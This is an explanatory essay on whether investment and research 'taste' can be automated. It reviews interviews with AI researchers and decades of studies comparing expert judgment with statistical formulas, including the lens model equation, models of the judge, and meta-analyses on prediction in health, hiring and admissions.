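# Can Taste Be Automated? What Research on Expert Prediction Says About Investing, Science and AI Alignment

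## What is taste, and why is it said to resist automation?

Taste, in investing and in research, is judgment about which options are worth pursuing, made before the results are in and without being able to fully explain the choice. An investor uses it to back a company that has no sales yet, and a scientist uses it to choose which problem to spend two years on. Many people in both fields believe taste will be the last skill to be automated, if it is automated at all. This belief can be tested: psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and AI researchers now run similar comparisons with AI systems. The belief matters a good deal in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, because it often remains unclear in that field, even years later, whether a choice was a good one.

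### Two versions of the claim

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast in 2025 that venture capital may be "one of the last remaining fields that people are still doing" once AI does everything else, according to Fortune. He was thinking of largely psychological skills, such as reading how founders react under pressure and keeping them from falling apart. He allowed that AI may become better at choosing investments, but said that "picking is the small part of the game" and that a firm's relationships are the larger part. His argument therefore doesn't depend on his picking companies better than a machine does.

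*Taste is the Moat*, an essay from another venture firm, Founder Collective, turns his remark into a claim about taste. It describes taste as "pattern recognition layered with values" and likens early-stage investing more to art criticism than to financial analysis. Both statements come from people with a financial stake in whether taste can be automated, and neither comes with data.

Among AI researchers, the claim is about which parts of their work will be automated first. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI systems becoming very good at programming first and at research as a whole only later. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas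 to be harder to automate. Some of them used the phrase "research taste". Two thought that generating ideas is easy and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 came through referrals and professional contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what the view is than of how common it is.

Forecasters have built the same order into their models. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the second when AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists research taste as an area of human advantage "for now", then suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a time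 and later master. Both claim that taste will come late, which is much weaker than claiming it will never come. Andreessen went further when he called it possible that the investor's job is "quite literally timeless".

### What research taste consists of

Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, gives the narrowest definition. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he describes research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he adds the ability to pick good ways of attacking them, and contrasts both with technique, meaning skills such as training models and programming. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

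Other researchers use "taste" for every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to follow up, which experiment would separate two explanations, and whether a finding is real or an artefact. This broad sense includes both strategic taste, which is the choice of problem or overall direction, and tactical taste, which is the choice of the next experiment and the interpretation of its results. The two differ most in how quickly a researcher learns of a mistake. A researcher may discover within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but can take months or years to discover that a problem was badly chosen. Evidence that a person or a machine has good tactical taste may therefore be only weak evidence of good strategic taste.

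### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

Choosing a problem combines prediction and valuation, two tasks that economists treat separately. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the standard account of a decision, in which someone must choose an action without knowing the state of the world. A prediction assigns probabilities to the possible states. A payoff function assigns a value to each combination of action and state, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by the probabilities. Textbooks usually take the payoff function as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has to spend time and thought working it out. They call this work "judgment", but "valuation" is less confusing because "judgment" has a much broader everyday meaning.

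Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. The bank needs more than a prediction to decide, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of fraud, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500. The expected loss from approving is then $50. If refusing an honest customer costs $20, the expected loss from refusing is $18 (90% of $20), so the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest customer costs $100, the expected loss from refusing rises to $90 and the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 10%.

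Research taste also combines prediction and valuation. Researchers predict whether an approach is a dead end and whether a result will hold up. Whether a problem matters also depends on what the researcher, or the world, wants. A machine could become excellent at prediction and leave valuation to people. Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction can even make valuation more useful, provided the decision-maker does not already expect payoffs to differ greatly between states. But they assume, in a footnote, that only humans can do valuation, and their paper offers no evidence that machines can't. The assumption looks less safe now that developers routinely train models on people's stated preferences.

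### The argument for resistance

The reasons that investors and researchers give fit together into an argument with five premises.

1. Taste is tacit: the people who have it cannot state the rules they follow.
2. Nobody can program what nobody can state.
3. Feedback on taste is slow and scarce, so there is little to learn from.
4. The cases that matter most are unlike past cases.
5. Part of the work consists of personal relationships, which better predictions do not replace.

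The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins by observing that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. People recognise a face at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and the result was still only one clue among several. Polanyi also drew on laboratory work in which experimenters flashed nonsense syllables at subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables.

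Polanyi thought that scientists' hunches may rest largely on perception of this kind, and he counted the capacity "to know good problems from bad ones" among the tacit powers. On his account, calling a problem good implies a prediction that one's own efforts can solve it and a value judgment that the solution would be worth those efforts. He thought tacit knowledge could be partly analyzed. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and some subjects in the shock experiments worked out the pattern and avoided the shocks deliberately. But he thought such analysis stays incomplete, because applying any maxim takes a skill that the maxim does not describe.

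All this supports the first premise well but the second much less than it seems to, because Polanyi was arguing against explicit rules, and programmers no longer build AI systems by writing explicit rules. Agrawal and colleagues recount that in the 1960s and 1970s experts wrote down rules for a program to follow, and that by the 1980s it was clear such programs could not cope with the complexity of most real settings, as the second premise predicts. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples together with the right answers, such as photographs with names, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers fit, without anyone stating the rule. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) write that these algorithms infer implicit rules from patterns in data, where older software followed a script. Face recognition, one of Polanyi's examples, is also Agrawal and colleagues' example of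 a skill that people have but cannot codify, and that machine learning has captured.

The shock experiments support the same conclusion. Their subjects learned only from syllables paired with outcomes, which is close to how a model learns. A person's inability to explain a judgment therefore does not by itself prevent automation, as long as there are enough examples to learn from. The main question is then whether enough examples exist.

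Olah writes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year by which to judge their taste. At three a year, a thirty-year career yields ninety. If ninety results are too few for a machine to learn from, it is unclear how they were enough for the researcher, and a machine can pool results from thousands of careers. One possible explanation is that people also learn taste from each other. Olah suggests asking a mentor to score one's ideas from 1 to 10 as a quick substitute for testing them. This method also passes on the mentor's mistakes. Olah reprints a comment from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who attributed most of his own research errors to heeding criticism from mentors he respected. Olah agrees in part but warns of survivorship bias.

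A doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed argued that taste is hard to automate because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data and miss the exceptions. The student acknowledged that experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick out the exceptional idea. Anthropic argues, however, that ideas which overturn a field arrive years apart and that most progress in AI is incremental. If so, models could miss the exceptional ideas and still be able to automate all but a small share of the work.

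Four of the five premises are about judgment, and the other is about relationships. A founder may want an investor's introductions and support whether a person or a machine selected the company.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

What remains of the argument is mostly a set of claims about how well people and machines predict. Four questions put them to the test:

1. Do experts predict outcomes, and how well?
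2. Do experts agree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments?
3. Does a simple formula predict as well as they do?
4. Does a trained AI model?

If experts do not predict outcomes, their taste may be a real feeling, but it offers no predictive skill for a machine to copy. If a formula with two or three inputs predicts as accurately as experts do, the part of their judgment they cannot put into words adds little to their accuracy. None of the four questions is about valuation or relationships.

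We can define our terms with an invented example. Two investors, Ruth and Omar, each rank six start-ups from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). A simple formula ranks the same companies by how many years the founders have worked in their industry. The true order is the companies' ranking by sales five years later.

| Company | Sales after five years | Ruth | Omar | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
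| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The founders' years in the industry are a cue, meaning information about a case that a person or a formula uses to predict its outcome. Sales after five years are the criterion, the outcome used to score the prediction. Validity is how well the prediction tracks the criterion, usually expressed as a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Ruth's validity here is 0.49 and Omar's is 0.09. Tests of AI systems use the same measure. *TastyBench*, for instance, uses the correlation between a model's ranking of research papers and a reference ranking as a proxy for the model's taste.

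Reliability is how closely judges agree with one another, or how closely one judge agrees with himself when judging the same cases again. The correlation between Ruth's ranking and Omar's is 0.60, which is higher than the validity of either ranking. They share an idea of what a promising company looks like that is only partly right. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they can predict, although severe disagreement shows that some of them cannot.

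The formula's apparently decisive win, with a validity of 0.89, may mean nothing if its author looked at the sales figures first and then searched for a cue to fit them. With only six companies, anyone who tries twenty useless cues, unrelated to one another, has about an even chance of finding one that tracks sales this closely, either positively or negatively. The remedy is to settle on the formula first and then score it on unseen cases, meaning companies that were not used to choose it. Investors also need to record their ratings before the sales figures are out, because a rating that Ruth recalls afterwards is not a prediction. A language model's rating of a company is not a prediction either if the model's training text includes how the company later fared.

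## How can an expert be compared with a formula, and why might the formula win?

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the standard way to compare an expert with a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Both predict the same outcome for the same cases, and researchers score their predictions against what happened. The expert combines the cues in his head, which psychologists call clinical judgment in any field because the dispute began among clinical psychologists. The formula combines the cues in a fixed way, so the same input always produces the same prediction. This is called mechanical prediction, and it ranges from adding two test scores to running a trained model.

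*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main ground rules for comparing an expert with a formula. Both should use exactly the same data, and the formula's success should not be due to luck, as it might have been with the six start-ups. To rule out luck, researchers can test the formula on new cases, fix its weights beforehand, or use a sample large enough that chance hardly matters.

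Researchers often break the first rule, usually in the expert's favour. One such study from Meehl's book, which Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation fitted to an earlier group. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades using those two numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form, another interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. The counselors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the actual grades for men and 0.69 for women, while the clerk's correlated 0.45 and 0.70. The differences were not statistically significant, so the extra information gave the counselors no measurable advantage.

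If an expert has more information than the formula but does no better, the extra information has not helped him. If he does better, it is hard to tell whether he combined the cues better or knew something that the formula could also have used.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, raises the objection that the experiments may not reflect how experts naturally work. Experts may not know which features they attend to, so a list of cues drawn up with their help could omit important ones. This is a fair objection to studies in which experts see only a sheet of scores, but it applies much less to the Minnesota counselors, who met the students and could attend to anything they liked.

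### Collecting cues and combining them

Meehl's comparison tests only one part of an expert's work, which is combining cues. An investor who interviews a founder and notices that she dodges questions about costs has collected a cue. The investor combines cues when deciding how much this should count against her strong early sales. A formula can take the investor's impression as an input, scored from 1 to 5, just as it takes the sales figure. So even if the formula wins, an expert may still be needed to collect the cues.

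In a study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated each biopsy on nine features, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' feature ratings did predict survival modestly, so those ratings contained useful information that the doctors failed to capture in their overall ratings.

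Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are generally good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining different kinds of information. He cites research on chess, in which grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at. Much of what investors and researchers call taste may be this skill in choosing what to look at, which isn't tested when the expert and the formula are both given a ready-made list of cues.

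It isn't always clear whether an impression is a cue or a combination of cues the expert has already made. An investor's overall impression of a founder could count as either. Dawes and his co-authors suggest treating even a general liking for an interviewee as one more input and checking whether it improves the prediction.

### The lens model equation

An equation from the 1960s shows how much an expert must know to beat a formula. It builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which cues stand between a judge and the outcome, like a lens. A researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the expert's judgments. The expert's validity, r, is then:

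r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is how predictable the outcome is from the cues: the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum.
- Rs is how consistently the expert uses the cues: the correlation between his judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is how well his weights match the best ones: the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums.
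- C is valid knowledge that the weighted sums miss: the correlation between what is left over in the expert's judgments and what is left over in the outcomes.

The first term is the part of the expert's accuracy that a formula can reproduce, and the second is everything else. Rs falls below 1 whenever the expert departs from his usual weights, whether because he is tired or because he has noticed something important. C measures how well those departures predict the part of the outcome that the formula misses.

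Suppose an investor rates several hundred start-ups from a handful of cues, with Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.75 and G = 0.9. If C is zero, his validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.41. A weighted sum fitted to his ratings uses the same imperfect weights but applies them consistently, so Rs becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best formula, fitted to the companies' actual results, has a validity of 0.60.

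The investor can make up the difference only through C. The product of the two square roots, 0.80 and 0.66, is 0.53, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.05 to his validity. He beats the model of himself only if C exceeds about 0.26, and the best formula only if C exceeds about 0.37. The things he sees that the formula misses must therefore predict the outcome well enough to make up for his inconsistency and, if he is up against the best formula, for any faults in his weights.

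Tacit knowledge can raise either G or C. An investor who weighs the cues well but can't state the weights has tacit knowledge that raises G, and a formula can copy it. The claim that taste resists automation depends on the tacit knowledge that raises C. A machine may be able to capture some of that too. If it comes from a cue that nobody recorded, someone can start recording that cue, unless it is one of the rare, decisive facts known as broken-leg cues. If it comes from a pattern among the recorded cues, a more flexible model may learn it from enough cases.

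Measured values of C tend to be small. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reports an average of 0.05 across the studies it pooled, although it counted C as zero for many experiments that had not reported it. The average was 0.17 where the judges were experts, and 0.13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as investors and researchers usually do. Both averages are below the example's threshold of 0.26, but that threshold depends on the other three terms.

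### Models of the judge

A weighted sum fitted to an expert's own judgments is called a model of the judge (the older literature calls the method bootstrapping). To build one, a researcher asks the expert to judge a set of cases, records the cues for each case, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the expert's judgments. The expert doesn't have to explain his reasoning, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the cases turned out.

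In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) had in mind experts who only occasionally learn whether their predictions were right, such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre. To test the method, he needed a task with known outcomes, so he used judgments Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had worked from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, and their judgments could be checked against the patients' actual diagnoses. Clinicians believed that the task required reading the whole pattern of scores, which should have made it hard to do with a weighted sum.

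The typical clinician's judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. In 86% of cases, the model was more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was built from. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate 72% of the time. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the best clinician.

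In Goldberg's data, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08 for the typical clinician. By the equation, he would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match his own model and about 0.38 to match the best formula. The clinicians did know something that their models missed, but too little to predict as well as the models did.

However, the gain from modelling was small and not universal. In one of the seven patient groups, the typical clinician beat his model by 0.20 to 0.13. Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35, better than the typical model. Averaging also cancels out random error and keeps some of the valid knowledge that a model leaves out (C for the averaged judgment was 0.13). But it requires every expert to judge every case.

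Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tried the method on his own department's admissions in *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971). He compared the committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings faculty gave the same students a few years later. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ones, and the predictions of a model of the committee correlated 0.25. Two of the standard measures in the applicants' files, used alone, predicted the later ratings better than the committee did. Dawes concluded that the committee's attempts to assess other qualities had made its judgments worse.

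That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, and with so few the true figure could easily be 0.4 higher or lower. The committee had also already used its judgment to reject the weakest applicants, which left it less room to show skill among the students it admitted.

By 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of these models. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to try to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their models 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models beat their loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly,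 better than the average officer or the average model.

### Equal and random weights

In 1971 Dawes thought a model of an expert could beat the expert because it kept the expert's valid principles and dropped the effects of fatigue, headaches, boredom and whichever application the expert had read last. In his 1972 talk *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he quoted this explanation and said he had been wrong.

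He had asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights. The assistant put all the cues on a common scale and made sure each counted in the right direction, so that better grades, for instance, always raised a student's predicted score. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 such formulas for each task and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations Dawes reported in 1979 between predictions and outcomes. The last column is for a formula fitted to outcomes in one set of cases and tested on another.

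| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 Illinois students predict the grades of 90 others | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon students predict the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon committee's ratings against later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
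| Volunteers estimate values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights matched or beat the judges in every task, and they beat the models of the judges in three of the five. Equal weights did better still. In the two grade-prediction tasks, equal weights beat weights fitted to outcomes, probably because there were too few students. Dawes says fitted weights are worth using only with at least 15 to 20 cases per cue, and these studies had nine per cue. The judges in the second and third rows were graduate students, not experts.

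Weights matter so little because formulas that use the same cues in the same direction give similar answers. For example, if cues X and Y are uncorrelated, a formula that counts X twice and Y once makes predictions that correlate 0.80 with those of a formula that counts Y twice and X once. If the cues themselves correlate 0.5, as grades and test scores might, the predictions correlate 0.93. An expert can therefore get a high G just by knowing which cues matter and in which direction.

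Weighted sums can also predict outcomes that do not follow a weighted sum. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from multiplying pairs of features (size, elongation and grayness), and equal weights still reached 0.97. The method requires that more of a cue is always better, or always worse, whatever the other cues are. It would do badly with a cue that changes direction, such as two years without sales, which may be normal for a drug company but a terrible sign for a restaurant.

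*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used random weights to isolate the effect of consistency. The data covered 847 candidates for management jobs, in one sample from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The outcome to be predicted was a supervisor's later rating of the person's work. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, with either one set for every candidate (the consistent version) or a new set for each candidate (the inconsistent version). They ran each version 10,000 times.

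| Sample | Psychologists' overall rating | Inconsistent random weights | Consistent random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 consistent sets beat the psychologists in both samples. At the financial company 77% did, by a small margin on average. The "best weights" column overstates the formula's accuracy because Yu and Kuncel fitted those weights to the same candidates they scored them on, but the random and equal weights don't have this problem. The psychologists may also have had information beyond the seven ratings, such as résumés and test results. They may therefore have scored low because they weighted the ratings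 erratically or because they deliberately used extra facts that didn't help, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the formula needed only the psychologists' own seven ratings.

### What a copy captures

The argument that taste resists automation relies partly on the premises that experts cannot state their rules and that feedback is scarce. Models of the judge weaken both premises. Goldberg's models learned from clinicians' judgments, so the clinicians did not have to state their rules and the models needed no feedback on outcomes. At least some of an expert's taste can therefore be copied even if the expert cannot explain it.

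Models built from the clinicians' weights beat models with random weights by only 0.01. If the clinicians' weights had reflected special insight, the gap should have been larger, so the part of their judgment that the models copied was probably fairly simple. The copies did well mainly because they were consistent. Any deeper skill must lie in choosing and reading the cues or in what C measures. If the judges all overrate the same cue, a model copied from them will too.

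These studies are about predicting how people and firms will turn out from a short list of cues that someone had already chosen. This resembles an investor's first screening of companies. It is less like choosing a research problem, where much of the work may be finding out which cues are relevant.

The Oregon department later used a formula for its first screening. According to Dawes and colleagues, a minimum score based on grades and test results would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee had rejected and none of those it had accepted. Before relying on the rule, Dawes tested it on the next year's applicants. He told the rest of the committee that they would see only people who had passed, then secretly included anyone below the line who seemed to have a special strength that the scores had missed. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly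 enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the line with a particular strength, another above it had a comparable one.

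## What have the meta-analyses found?

Meta-analyses are better evidence than single studies, because supporters of either side can find single studies that suit them. In a meta-analysis, researchers state what counts as a fair comparison, search for every study that qualifies, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. They can also check whether the average changes with the type of expert, task or information.

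*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the oldest comparison Meehl found, which shows how little one study can settle. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on 21 factors and used the total to predict who would violate parole. Among the men he expected to succeed, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Among those he expected to fail, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51%. The formula clearly beat each psychiatrist at one task and roughly tied at the other. It also classified every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

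### Health and behaviour

The best-known meta-analysis is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It covers 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted human health or behaviour, and leaves out predictions about things such as the weather. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formulas did clearly better in 63 studies (46%) and the experts in eight (6%), while the two roughly tied in 65 (48%). Grove and colleagues called a study a tie if the methods differed by less than 0.1 on their common scale, which Recht describes as about five percentage points of accuracy.

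These shares depend partly on how the studies are analysed. Other analyses of the same studies found a clear win for the formulas in 33% to 47% of them and for the experts in 6% to 16%. Later summaries also round the figures. In a preface to a reissue of his book, which Pollock reproduces, Meehl puts the experts' share at "not more than 5 percent", although eight out of 136 is 5.9%. On any of these counts, formulas seldom do clearly worse than the experts but often do no better.

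Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies with 92 separate results. Overall, the statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In the 48 results that met the strictest criteria, the gain in accuracy was 13%. According to Recht, 52% of those 48 favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. The gain varied with what the clinicians were predicting, where the data came from, the type of formula, and how much information each side had.

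### Hiring and admissions

Hiring is closer to what an investor does when assessing a founder. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies containing 25 comparisons in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome for job candidates, employees or students. The experts had all the information the formula used, and could have more. Kuncel and colleagues also excluded formulas whose cues the original researchers had chosen after seeing which ones correlated with the outcome.

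The table gives the average correlations between predictions and outcomes. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less accurately for another, so Kuncel and colleagues calculated its validity in more than one way. The "ideal weights" column shows the estimated correlation if the formula's weights came from the whole population. The "new cases" column shows the estimate if an employer took the weights from one sample and applied them to new people.

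| Outcome | Comparisons | Experts | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's lead is large for job performance, but on the stricter estimate it disappears for two of the five outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues' headline result, an improvement of more than 50% in predicting job performance, uses the ideal weights. On the stricter estimate, which is for new cases, the improvement is 43%. An employer that keeps updating its weights as it hires should get an improvement between the two.

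Before these adjustments, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 results. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

### What the difference means for decisions

If predictions and outcomes both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a correlation of r gives a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of picking the better of two candidates, with the angle in radians. For job performance, the experts' correlation of 0.28 means they pick the better candidate 59 times in 100. The formula's correlation of 0.40 to 0.44 means it does so 63 to 65 times. Someone who switched from expert judgment to the formula would make about four or five more correct choices in every hundred, but would still get more than a third wrong.

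The result is similar when hiring from a larger pool. Suppose a company hires 30 of 100 applicants, and half of the applicants would do the job acceptably. Choosing at random would yield 15 acceptable employees, following the experts' ranking about 19, and following the formula's about 21. The formula thus adds about six acceptable employees and the experts about four, so relying on the experts loses about a third of the gain. Kuncel and colleagues estimate the loss at about a quarter. Two more acceptable employees would be hard to notice in one year, which may help explain why experts don't see that a formula would do better.

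### Where the judges lose accuracy

Karelaia and Hogarth used the lens model equation to study where judges lose accuracy. Their 2008 paper covers 249 task environments (sets of conditions under which people made judgments) from 86 papers. The averages given here come from the 2007 working version, which covers a slightly different set of 259 environments and almost 320,000 judgments.

The judges' consistency (Rs) averaged 0.80, and the match between their weights and the best ones (G) averaged 0.81. The best weighted sum of the cues had an average validity of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for a model of the judge and 0.55 for the judge. Imperfect weights therefore lowered the judges' validity by about 0.15. Inconsistency lowered it by about another 0.09, net of the small gain from their unmodelled knowledge (C averaged 0.05). By the same conversion as before, replacing the average judge with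 a model of that judge raises the share of correct choices between two options from 68 or 69 in 100 to 72.

These validities are much higher than those in the hiring studies, mainly because of the tasks. About four-fifths of the environments were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues and a rule the experimenter had invented. Judges were worse at finding the right weights when there were more cues. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three.

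Several of Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that a model of the judge has a smaller advantage over the judge in work that resembles investing or research. The advantage was smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, when the cues overlapped, and when the judges had expertise or a chance to learn the task. In environments with more than three cues, judges who found or assessed the cues themselves reached a validity of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given them. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap.

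Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges improved with practice, but found no evidence that learning the outcome of each case helped them. Information about how the cues were related to the outcome did help. If this holds outside the laboratory, scarce feedback may not be the only reason taste develops slowly. An investor who saw results sooner would not necessarily develop better taste, because somebody would also have to analyze the results and work out which cues had mattered.

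### Meta-analyses of models of the judge

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only models of the judge. It excluded experiments that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, on the grounds that working experts rarely get such feedback. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices, most of them students. On average, the model's validity was 0.07 higher than the judge's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

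In Kaufmann and Wittmann's list of results, the model is ahead in 35 tasks, level to two decimal places in six and behind in 11. They count 42 positive results, which seems to include ties. The median lead was 0.04. The average is higher partly because of a study in which eight students judged people's attitudes and the models led by 0.73 and 0.67. Those two figures look doubtful, since an earlier review by Colin Camerer put the lead in the same study at 0.08.

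The models' average lead was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with an interval for the experts from −0.07 to 0.10. This analysis therefore suggests that a model does about as well as the expert whose judgments it copies, but doesn't establish that it does better.

Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer estimates that correct for measurement error. Poorly measured outcomes make both correlations, and the gap between them, look smaller than they are. Correcting for this and similar problems raised the model's average lead to 0.23. It also made the lead over experts larger than the lead over novices (0.22 against 0.17), reversing the uncorrected result. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann had also found in 2013 that such corrections favour the model. The two analyses used somewhat different sets of studies, and the reversal means that neither is good evidence on whether expertise reduces the model's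 lead. The uncorrected figure is more useful for deciding whether to use a model, because real decisions also rely on imperfect measurements.

### Do the objections hold up?

Extra information may help an expert now and then, but it hasn't removed the formula's average advantage. This bears on a common complaint that the studies deprive experts of the information they normally use. In at least seven of Kuncel and colleagues' 25 comparisons, the experts had information that the formula did not use, such as extra test results or a student's plans, and the formula still had the higher correlation in six. The seventh was the study of 38 graduate students. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, an earlier paper on the same 136 studies, attribute the eight wins for experts to a mixture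 of chance and extra information.

Investors rely heavily on interviews, but Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the data included a clinical interview. The largest admissions study that Kuncel and colleagues used, from US Navy personnel research published in 1947, covers 3,246 people. Interviewers who could see candidates' ability scores predicted later academic results less accurately than the scores alone did, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.50. Interviews may still be useful for collecting cues.

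Grove and colleagues found that the formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the judges were. Spengler and Pilipis (2015), whose results appear in the lecture slides *EBDM session2*, put the effect of experience on clinicians' accuracy at about 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 54% of the time. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but had no higher validity. However, very few studies give experts and novices the same cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only one that did so directly, a weather forecasting study with two experts and two students.

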